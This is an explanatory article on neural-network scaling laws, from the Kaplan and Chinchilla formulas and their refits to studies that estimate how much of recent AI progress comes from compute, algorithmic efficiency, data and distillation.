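# Scaling Laws as the Main Drivers of AI Progress, and Whether That Is Good or Bad News

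## What scaling laws are and what is claimed from them

A scaling law in machine learning is a fitted formula that relates a neural network's error to the resources used to train it. Researchers obtain one by training many models of different sizes, recording the error of each and fitting a curve to the results. The best-known scaling laws concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and relate error to the size of the model, the amount of text it trains on and the amount of arithmetic the training takes. The curves have been smooth over very wide ranges. Many researchers have drawn the broader conclusion from them that growth in these few inputs accounts for most of the recent progress in AI, and some expect further growth in the same inputs to bring more progress.

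### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters. A language model trains on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens. Researchers write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens.

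In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model takes in a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Pretraining consists of repeating this process over billions or trillions of tokens.

Loss measures a model's prediction error. It is the average "surprisal", the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token, as Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence*. If a model gives the true token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is 0.69 nats (the unit of loss), and it is zero if the model is certain and right. Loss also measures compression, because a model that predicts a text well makes it possible to store that text in fewer bits. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e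 raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens. Scores also depend on the training data and on how text is cut into tokens, so comparisons need care, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training consumes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications). Kaplan and colleagues give the usual estimate for the transformer, the standard design of language models. Running the model on one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice that again. Training therefore costs about 6N operations per token, and the whole run costs

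C ≈ 6ND.

The classic scaling laws don't cover two later uses of compute, reinforcement learning (RL) and inference. In RL, which follows pretraining, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Inference compute is the compute a finished model uses when it works on a task. Raschka (2026), in *Categories of Inference-Time Scaling for Improved LLM Reasoning*, says that answers improve when more compute and time are used on each one.

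### Power laws and the formula of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at the AI company OpenAI, trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. When neither data nor training time held a model back, its loss followed

L = (Nc / N)^0.076,

where Nc is a fitted constant. This is a power law: multiplying the input by some factor always multiplies the output by a corresponding factor, whatever the starting point. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. That holds for the step from one million parameters to two million and equally for the step from one billion to two.

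Taking logarithms of both sides turns the formula into log L = 0.076 × log Nc − 0.076 × log N, the equation of a straight line with a slope of −0.076. On a log-log plot, where each equal step along an axis multiplies the value by ten, the measurements fall along that line, and a forecaster can extend it with a ruler. On ordinary axes, the same curve drops steeply and then seems to go flat. Under the formula, the loss keeps falling as N grows, but each further reduction by the same percentage requires multiplying N by the same factor.

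The team found two more laws of the same form, with an exponent of 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. The compute law assumes that the compute is divided well between model size and data. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and this trend held across eight orders of magnitude. The finding that the network's shape mattered little was almost as important for the later argument. With the number of parameters fixed, the network's proportions could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss, and a model with 6 layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48. At least within the transformer family, scale affected the loss far more than design did. The fitted constants have no deeper meaning because, as the paper notes, they depend on the vocabulary and on how the text is split into tokens.

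A single formula joined parameters and data. If p and q are the exponents for each,

L = ((Nc / N)^(p/q) + Dc / D)^q.

The formula reduces to the law for parameters when data is unlimited, because the second term vanishes, and to the law for data when model size is unlimited. If only one of the two grows, the other comes to limit further improvement.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in the compute budget C should go into a larger model, with model size N growing as C^0.73 and data D as only C^0.27. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) remarks that this looks odd at first, because the loss formula has a larger exponent for data than for model size, so extra data should lower the loss faster. But a larger model learns more from each token, so it needs fewer tokens and training steps to reach a given loss. Reaching a low loss with the least compute therefore meant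 training very large models and stopping early.

### The formula of 2022

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer from over 400 training runs, on models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. Their law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. No model can remove this part of the loss, because text is partly unpredictable and a sentence can go on in more than one sensible way. The term A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. Together, these penalties make up the reducible part of the loss. Without E, a pure power law would fall towards zero if extended far enough, and Kaplan and colleagues had already written that the trend must flatten before then. With E included, the log-log line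 for total loss bends as it nears the floor, while each penalty is still a straight line when plotted against its own variable.

The formula also gives the best way to split a compute budget between model size and text. Since C = 6ND, a larger model on the same budget must train on less text. The best split is where shifting a little compute from one to the other no longer lowers the loss, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. It follows that N should grow as C raised to the power β/(α+β). Hoffmann and colleagues estimated this exponent in three ways. Tracing the lowest loss reached at each level of compute across many training curves gave 0.50. Training models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets, and finding the size with the lowest loss at each, gave 0.49. Fitting the formula itself gave 0.46. By all three estimates, model and data should grow about equally. For a hundredfold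 increase in compute, equal growth means a model ten times larger and ten times the text, while the 2020 exponents give a model about 29 times larger and 3.5 times the text.

They tested the advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. This used roughly as much compute as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0 percent, and it was cheaper to run.

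Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the earlier paper's error on its learning-rate schedule, the plan for making training adjustments smaller as a run proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule length for every run, so readings taken partway through overstated the loss that a properly planned shorter run would reach. This biased the results toward large models. Many of the 2020 models were also very small, under 100 million parameters, and the trend curves slightly at larger sizes.

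*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes most of the gap to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers, out of N. These are a small share of the total in a large model, but by the paper's approximation, a model with about 10 million other parameters has equally many embedding parameters. The paper assumed that the 2022 law was true, simulated 20 models of the sizes used in 2020, counted their parameters as Kaplan and colleagues had, and got an exponent close to 0.73. If that is right, the learning-rate schedule explains little of the gap, and the 2020 exponent was a local slope that describes small models fairly well but is a poor guide for large ones.

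The 2022 optimum gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it leaves out the cost of running the model, which grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of use. Developers therefore commonly train smaller models on far more text than is optimal for training alone.

### A worked example, and the trouble with the constants

Hoffmann and colleagues reported the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the penalty for finite size is 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34, or 0.08, and the penalty for finite data is 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28, or 0.16. Adding these to the floor of 1.69 gives a predicted loss of about 1.94. The same calculation for Gopher gives penalties of 0.05 for size and 0.25 for data, and a predicted loss of 1.99. Gopher's larger size lowers its predicted loss by less than its smaller dataset raises it.

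Training with ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens takes a hundred times the compute. The penalties fall to 0.04 and 0.09, and the loss to about 1.81. The total loss drops by under 7 percent, but the reducible part halves, from 0.25 to 0.12. Another hundredfold increase in compute would halve it again, to 0.06, for a loss of 1.75. The first step is like raising the probability the model typically assigns to the true next token from 14 percent to 16 percent. The formula predicts only loss, so it can't be used to determine whether such a slight change matters to anyone using the model.

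*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of dots in a published graph, refitted the formula, and found constants that fit much better than these. Part of the original error came from rounding. Printing β as 0.28 instead of the fitted 0.2849 inflates the data penalty by around 13 percent at typical dataset sizes. The rest came from a software setting that stopped the original fit too early, as one of its lead authors confirmed. The early stop also produced implausibly narrow error margins, which Besiroglu and colleagues estimate would have required some 600,000 training runs.

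| | Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E (floor) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A and α (model size) | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| B and β (data) | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.4 and 0.366 |
| Loss at 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss at ten times both | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Best tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The refit resolves an inconsistency in the 2022 paper. The paper's fitted formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla was trained on 20, in line with the paper's other two methods. With the new constants, all three methods agree. At the best split, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. For Chinchilla, these values are 0.028 and 0.027 with the refitted constants, and 0.028 and 0.046 with the original ones.

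The two curves nearly coincide at Chinchilla's scale, but their floors differ, so extrapolating from them gives different estimates of how much further loss can fall. The printed constants forecast a loss of 1.81 after a hundredfold increase in compute. The refit puts the floor, below which no model of any size could go, at 1.82.

More recent work has not removed this looseness. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which searches for the five constants from every point on a grid (4,500 starting points in the original version) and keeps the result with the smallest error. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports that the constants shift on the same data when the fit measures error on the logarithm of the loss instead of the loss itself. The form of the equation can also be improved. *Skaling* (2026) combines the separate exponents of the 2022 law with the 2020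 idea that the two penalties interact instead of adding up. On one large collection of runs, this cut the error of extrapolations in model size by about two thirds, though it did hardly better than the 2022 form for the most distant extrapolations.

### From measurements to a thesis

The idea that a few inputs drive AI developed alongside these formulas. Danny Hernandez, a researcher on OpenAI's Foresight team, measured these inputs and described the results in an interview with Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*. Hernandez and Dario Amodei, who also co-wrote the 2020 scaling paper, counted the operations used in the largest training runs. The number of operations doubled about every two years from the 1960s to 2012, in step with Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips. From 2012 to 2018 it grew tenfold each year,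 or 300,000-fold in all.

Hernandez credits the change to AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that beat hand-built image-recognition systems by a wide margin and made heavy spending on training look worthwhile. Compute could then rise faster than the other inputs because the world already had a large stock of graphics chips, used for video games and other work, that buyers could switch to AI at once, while new researchers take years to train.

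A companion study measured algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that let developers reach the same result with less compute. It found that methods had become 25 times more efficient at the same tasks. Compute had grown 300,000-fold, but Hernandez did not conclude that it accounted for nearly all the progress. The OpenAI analysis named three drivers (compute, algorithms and data), and Hernandez said that the compute measurements did not show which mattered most, only that one of the three was now well measured. This caution was sound, because how fast an input grew does not show how much it contributed.

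Later versions of the thesis were bolder and had to account for new techniques. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that a project in mid-2023 gave the company confidence that it could scale up the training of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Pachocki does not consider this a departure from training bigger predictors, though it looked like one from outside. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026 with a curve of OpenAI's own pretraining losses, he grants that developers use a variety of methods but holds that these are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence produced by one much simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. An earlier version of this view is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods which exploit more computation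 eventually outperform others.

### Three claims under one name

The claim that scaling drives AI can mean any of three things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

The narrowest claim, that loss follows a smooth law, has the best support, though the evidence supports the general shape of the curve more than any particular set of constants. The 2022 law's advice held up for Chinchilla, at nearly 200 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets in the experiments, but this tested only how to split a budget and compared just two large models. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw a slight bend in their trend at high compute. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that smooth scaling appeared only after engineers had solved other problems well enough to stop them from holding training back, including data supply, the coordination of many chips, the choice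 of training settings and numerical instability. On this account, the law describes training that goes well, and its formula leaves out the skilled work needed to keep it going well.

A second, much stronger claim is that a few inputs explain most of the gains in what models can do. For this to be true, lower loss must bring greater ability, and those inputs must outweigh everything else that changed over the same years. Their contribution can be hard to separate from other causes. Chinchilla beat Gopher by 7.6 points on MMLU with the same compute, and one could credit either the extra text, which is an input, or the discovery of a better way to divide a compute budget, which is algorithmic progress. Mowshowitz objects that loss measures only pretraining and so misses "at least half the picture", namely what developers do to a model afterwards. Pachocki would presumably answer that those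 later methods draw out what pretraining put in. Fitting loss against compute cannot settle this disagreement about where ability comes from.

Another claim is a forecast that the trend will continue. A scaling law predicts only how much loss will fall if parameters and data grow by a given amount. Whether they will grow depends on money, chips, electricity and the supply of text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a compute-optimal model with one trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens and 220 times the compute used for Gopher, and that one with ten trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion tokens and 22,500 times Gopher's compute. A new model does not have to use more compute than the last. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 on less compute than its immediate predecessor because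 it had put its effort into the later stages of training on a smaller model. Asked how to make such forecasts, Hernandez recommended extending the line while having some idea of what would stop it.

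## How much of the progress each driver explains

Whether a few inputs account for most of the recent gains in AI depends partly on how their contributions are measured. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists compute, algorithms and data as the drivers of progress at the frontier, meaning among the most capable models of the day, as OpenAI's earlier analysis did. These inputs come in different units, so researchers need a common measure to divide the credit among them, and they generally use compute.

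### Effective compute, and what it means to explain a gain

If a new training method reaches a given loss with half the compute an old method needed, it has a compute-equivalent gain of two. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by all such gains since a reference date. A developer who uses ten times the compute of a 2020 model, with methods four times as efficient, has 40 times the effective compute. Because the two factors multiply, researchers often compare them by their logarithms. In this example, compute accounts for 62 percent of the growth (log 10 / log 40), and efficiency accounts for the rest.

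The growth in efficiency is called algorithmic progress, but the term is imprecise because most studies measure compute and attribute the remaining improvement to "algorithms". Cleaner training text is therefore counted as algorithmic progress, since it reduces the compute needed for a given result just as a better network design does. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* prefers the term "software progress" for this reason.

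A claim that compute "explains" 80 percent of something can mean several things. It may be a share of variance, which measures how closely differences in compute among a set of models track the differences in their scores. It may be a share of growth, which measures how much of the rise in scores from an earlier model to a later one the added compute accounts for. Or it may be a causal claim about what would have happened if compute had stayed fixed while everything else went on as before. These can differ widely. For example, age accounts for nearly all of a child's growth between five and fifteen but for little of the difference in height among classmates, and you can't tell from either fact how tall the child would have grown on a poor diet.

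### The scores of 809 models

The largest study of the question is by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, corrected for guessing. They then fitted the equation

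log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder.

The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 for a score of 50 percent, −1.39 for 20 percent and 1.39 for 80 percent. This scale suits exam scores because they cannot pass 100 percent. The models are grouped into three release periods of nine months to a year. The period effect is the same for every model in a given period, and it captures algorithmic progress that the whole field shares. The developer effect captures a company's lasting advantage, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder includes whatever is specific to a single model.

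Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. Compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold over the period, or 3.7 tenfold steps, which adds 2.92 and would raise a model's score from 20 percent to about 82 percent. Shared progress in efficiency between the first and last periods was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, which adds 0.69 and would raise the same model's score from 20 percent to about 33 percent. With both changes, the model reaches 90 percent. The shared progress therefore adds 13 points if it comes before the extra compute and 8 points if it comes after, which is why the study divides the credit in log-odds rather than percentage points.

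Mertens and colleagues applied the equation to two comparisons. One tracks the best score in the data, which rose from 30.2 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 84.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The other holds the score roughly constant and tracks the smallest model from a major developer that reaches 15 percent.

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model, first period to last | Smallest model scoring at least 15 percent |
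|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute alone accounts for more than the whole rise in performance. The study's headline figure, that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, is instead based on compute's share of a top model's predicted performance level, which is 77 percent for Llama 2 70B and 88 percent for GPT-4.5. These shares depend on the starting point chosen for measuring compute, because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if the starting point is about 10^18 FLOP, but a different one would change them. The growth figures in the table don't depend on that choice, so they are the better evidence.

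Across all 809 models, however, compute explains only 32 percent of the variance in scores, and 47 percent is left unexplained. Most of these models are far from the frontier, and many are variants of one another. The data include 770 entries from a public leaderboard that are built on just 211 base models. A variant usually takes its compute figure from its base, so compute can't explain why two variants of the same base score differently. Efficiency also varies widely among the ten major developers' models. Even after allowing for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency scores as well as one at the 10th percentile with 41 times the compute. By the equation, that gap amounts to 1.3 in log-odds, which is large for two models of similar size but less than half the gain from a 5,000-fold increase in compute. Compute can therefore explain a small share of the variance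 between models and still explain a large share of the growth in scores.

The frontier result is less certain than it looks because it depends heavily on one coefficient, the average slope of 0.79. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models at the median compute, the slope was 1.10 for the smaller half and 0.47 for the larger half. At 0.47, a 5,000-fold increase in compute adds about 1.7 to the log-odds, which is two thirds of the observed rise instead of all of it, and the shared efficiency gain implied by the same fit grows from 7.5-fold to about 50-fold. This doesn't overturn the main estimate, because the larger half has only 61 models and errors in the compute figures would also flatten the slope.

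The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai. If it were ten times too high, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, and the unexplained penalty of 1.3 would shrink to 0.5. The penalty could reflect an overestimate of compute or a model that used its compute poorly. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without any models that rely on these estimates. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, and compute was still the largest contributor, at 1.5 in log-odds against 0.7 for shared progress. They also left out ten "reasoning" models, including OpenAI's o1, because there is no public data on how much compute these models use while answering. With those models included, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though compute remained the main factor. The data end in March 2025, so the result describes the period in which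 larger pretraining runs dominated and can't be applied unchanged to the models of late 2026.

Scale did most to raise the best score, but better methods and data did most to reduce the compute needed to match an existing one. The compute needed for a score of 15 percent fell about 50-fold among major developers and close to 8,000-fold when smaller ones are counted.

### An estimate from loss

An earlier and much-cited estimate uses loss instead of exam scores. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on standard collections of text. They started from the 2022 scaling law and replaced parameters N and tokens D with effective quantities that grow over time:

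N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)).

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are rates fitted to the data. If a later model reaches a lower loss than an earlier one with the same N and D, the fit attributes the difference to a or b. Compute is proportional to N × D, so better methods raise effective compute at the rate a + b, doubling it every ln 2 / (a + b) years. The estimated doubling time was 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

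At about this pace, efficiency would have grown 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Actual compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it accounted for 58 percent of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

Ho and colleagues also divided up the improvement in prediction itself using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages the improvement from adding each factor across every possible order of adding them. By this measure, scaling up models and datasets accounts for 60 to 95 percent of the gains and algorithms for 5 to 40 percent. The share due to algorithms shrank over time, from 41 percent of the improvement between a 2012 network and a 2016 one to 13 percent of the improvement between a 2018 transformer and Gopher in 2021.

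The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, and no pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Newer models also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of time from the effect of scale. Epoch AI reports that a later calculation with updated data kept the central estimate of about threefold a year but widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

Another difficulty is that the equation assumes all developers in a given year are equally efficient. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that companies with better methods may choose different amounts of compute. The estimate of algorithmic progress is too low if they tend to use more, because the fit then attributes some of the gains from their methods to compute, and too high if they tend to use less. The bias can be large,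 and its direction is unknown because the quality of a company's methods is mostly hidden.

### Improvements that grow with scale

If methods really became 22,000 times more efficient, it should be possible to find the inventions responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for them in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They ran ablation experiments on a small modern transformer, swapping one component at a time for an older version and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The components included the activation function (the simple non-linear step inside each layer), the way the network encodes word order, and the optimizer, which adjusts the parameters.

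Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains implied that the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that reads text one token at a time, but the measured figure at this small scale was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues then multiplied that figure by published estimates for innovations they had not tested: about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of the network on each token, up to 3 for better data, and about 1.6 for better ways to cut text into tokens. The result was only about 76, which leaves a gap of about 290-fold.

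Their proposed explanation is that the most important improvements are scale-dependent. They trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, none above 29 million parameters, and plotted loss against compute on log-log axes. The transformer's line was steeper, so its efficiency advantage grows with compute, whereas a parallel shift would give a constant advantage. Suppose the reducible loss of the old design falls as C^(−p) and that of the new design as C^(−q), with q larger than p. To match the new design at compute C, the old one needs compute proportional to C^(q/p), so the efficiency gain grows as C^(q/p − 1). If q is a quarter larger than p, every 10,000-fold increase in compute multiplies the gain by ten, with no new invention.

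In the experiments, the transformer's advantage rose from 7.9-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. It reaches about 77-fold when extrapolated to 2017 compute levels. At 2023 levels, around 10^22 FLOP, switching from LSTMs to early transformers alone gives a 352-fold gain. Moving from the 2020 split between model size and data to the 2022 one adds another 3.7-fold gain, which also depends on scale because the 2020 split suited only small models. All other innovations together add 2.6-fold. The total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times as large. For a developer limited to 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same years could be as little as 20-fold.

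This undermines the idea that compute and algorithms each account for a separate share of progress. Most of the 352-fold gain depended on the transformer, and most of it also depended on the growth in compute. The gain can't be divided between them, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its length and its width. Shapley values produce a split only because the method includes a rule for sharing joint gains. The blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives an example. Suppose that developers switched to transformers in 2018 and changed only scale afterwards, and that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold by 2025. The method of Ho and colleagues would show a tenfold gain from algorithms over those seven years, even though the algorithms had not changed.

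The rate of progress also depends on the starting point. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) compares the extra compute that 2020 methods would need to match a 2024 model with the compute that 2024 methods would save in matching a 2020 model. The two would be equal if every improvement cut compute by the same factor at all scales. Gundlach and colleagues show that such measures can differ widely. In their example, a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers gains 63 percent a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM, but nothing relative to an ordinary transformer, because its advantage over that model stays at about twofold.

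The LSTM experiments stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures rely on extending the line by about five orders of magnitude. Engineers have also spent far more time learning to tune large transformers than large LSTMs, and better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the gain they could account for when they varied the difference in slopes by 25 percent either way. Mertens and colleagues tested for a similar effect in their own data by letting the effect of compute differ between periods. The slope rose from 0.64 to 0.80, as scale-dependent progress would predict, but the difference was too uncertain to count as a finding. The exact multiplier of 352 is therefore doubtful, but the warning against treating efficiency as a function of time does not depend on it.

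### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Loss on old collections of text and scores on one exam are both narrow measures of what a model can do. Individual benchmarks also go out of date within a few years, as the best models approach full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale that covers a longer period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which resembles the one that testing agencies use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

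score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above that difficulty scores 73 percent, and a model two units above scores 88 percent. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to place all the models and benchmarks on one scale. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second must be harder, and the few good scores on it can then be used to identify which newer models are more capable. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. It used no information about dates or compute, so it did not assume the steady rise in capability over time that appeared in the results.

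Epoch AI builds its published index from 41 benchmarks on the same principle, and has since added Bayesian modelling, which attaches an uncertainty to each estimate. Only differences between models affect the predicted scores, so the scale's zero and unit are set by convention. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, which proposes several scales instead of one.

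The main assumption is that a single number can describe a model's ability. This works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explains 71 percent of the variation on average. But the errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on a test of software engineering and worse on one that requires locating images. The formula also assumes that every benchmark follows an S-curve of the same basic shape, and that shape determines how far apart two models are. A different curve could fit the scores about as well but stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. The distances between models are therefore less reliable than their order, and any estimate of the speed of progress uses those distances.

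To estimate efficiency gains, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* relates capability C to training compute F by C = k ln F + b, where k is the return to compute and b represents the quality of methods and data. The paper estimates k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation differ in size but share a training recipe. This avoids a problem in the other observational studies, where newer models are usually also larger. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The uncertainty is very large, from no improvement to 50-fold, mainly because k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the generations.

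Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year. Better methods and data would have produced 0.30 of that, a little over half, even with compute held fixed. Frontier compute grew about fivefold a year, which adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27, so the two parts add up to 0.57, close to the total of 0.55. But within the uncertainty range, the share from better methods and data could be anywhere from a fifth to nine tenths.

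Compute's share of about half is far below what Mertens and colleagues found. Some of the difference comes from their estimate for GPT-4.5 and the choice of benchmarks, but much of it probably comes from the choice of models. Every model that advanced the frontier of the index after October 2024, up to the paper's publication, was a reasoning model, and Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models. In the index calculation, gains from reinforcement learning and longer thinking count towards b, as if they were improvements in method, though both also use compute.

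### Better data, copied models and money

The term b, like the period effects in the other studies, also includes improvements in data. Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that data make up most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by taking a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2's recipe, and training small models on every combination. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data were equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, and the newer recipes to a 3.7-fold increase. Because they controlled both factors, their experiment is better evidence about cause than a regression on finished models.

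The evidence also comes only from small models. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text, and that the main value of new recipes was to make very large training runs possible. An experiment with small runs doesn't measure how much a recipe helps keep a huge run from failing. The gains from data and recipes also overlapped, as they did in the ablations. The two separate figures multiply to 44, but the newest data and recipe together produced a gain of about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

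Estimates of annual efficiency gains therefore differ according to what each one counts.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models on ten easy benchmarks, 2019–2025 | 1.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Sum of known innovations since the LSTM, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on standard texts, 2012–2023 | about 3 |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, shared progress only, 2023 to late 2024 | about 3.5 |
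| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmarks, frontier models | 6 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, including later stages of training | 10 |

Epoch AI guesses that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50, but gives a reason to doubt this estimate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so at tenfold a year the later model's methods and data would have to be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are recognisably similar. The disagreement over this rate also matters for predicting future progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress with no additional chips or staff. The rate of efficiency gains contributed more uncertainty to the result than all the other inputs combined.

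Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, causes a different problem. The small model learns more than it could from ordinary text with the same compute. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities and needed 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. This appears to be a thirtyfold gain in efficiency only because the calculation leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

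The 50-fold fall in compute that Mertens and colleagues found at a fixed score comes partly from distillation. It ends with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and training what remained to imitate the original. The compute recorded for it, 10^21.4 FLOP, covers about 100 billion tokens of training on the small model and none of the large model's training. Nvidia and Microsoft also have the largest developer effects in the study, each equivalent to about 60 times the compute of a small developer. Microsoft's Phi models are well known for being trained on synthetic data, which is text that other models wrote. Some of this "secret sauce" is therefore likely to be other models' compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes known distilled models for this reason. Distillation distorts the estimates less at the frontier, since the most capable model has no better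 model to imitate.

Engineering work can also count twice, as a gain in efficiency and as growth in compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical company whose chips do 60 percent of the work they are capable of. The company buys a larger cluster, the new connections between chips cause delays, and the figure drops to 40 percent until engineers bring it back to 60. The engineers might report a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but multiplying that gain by the growth in the company's compute would count the same improvement twice.

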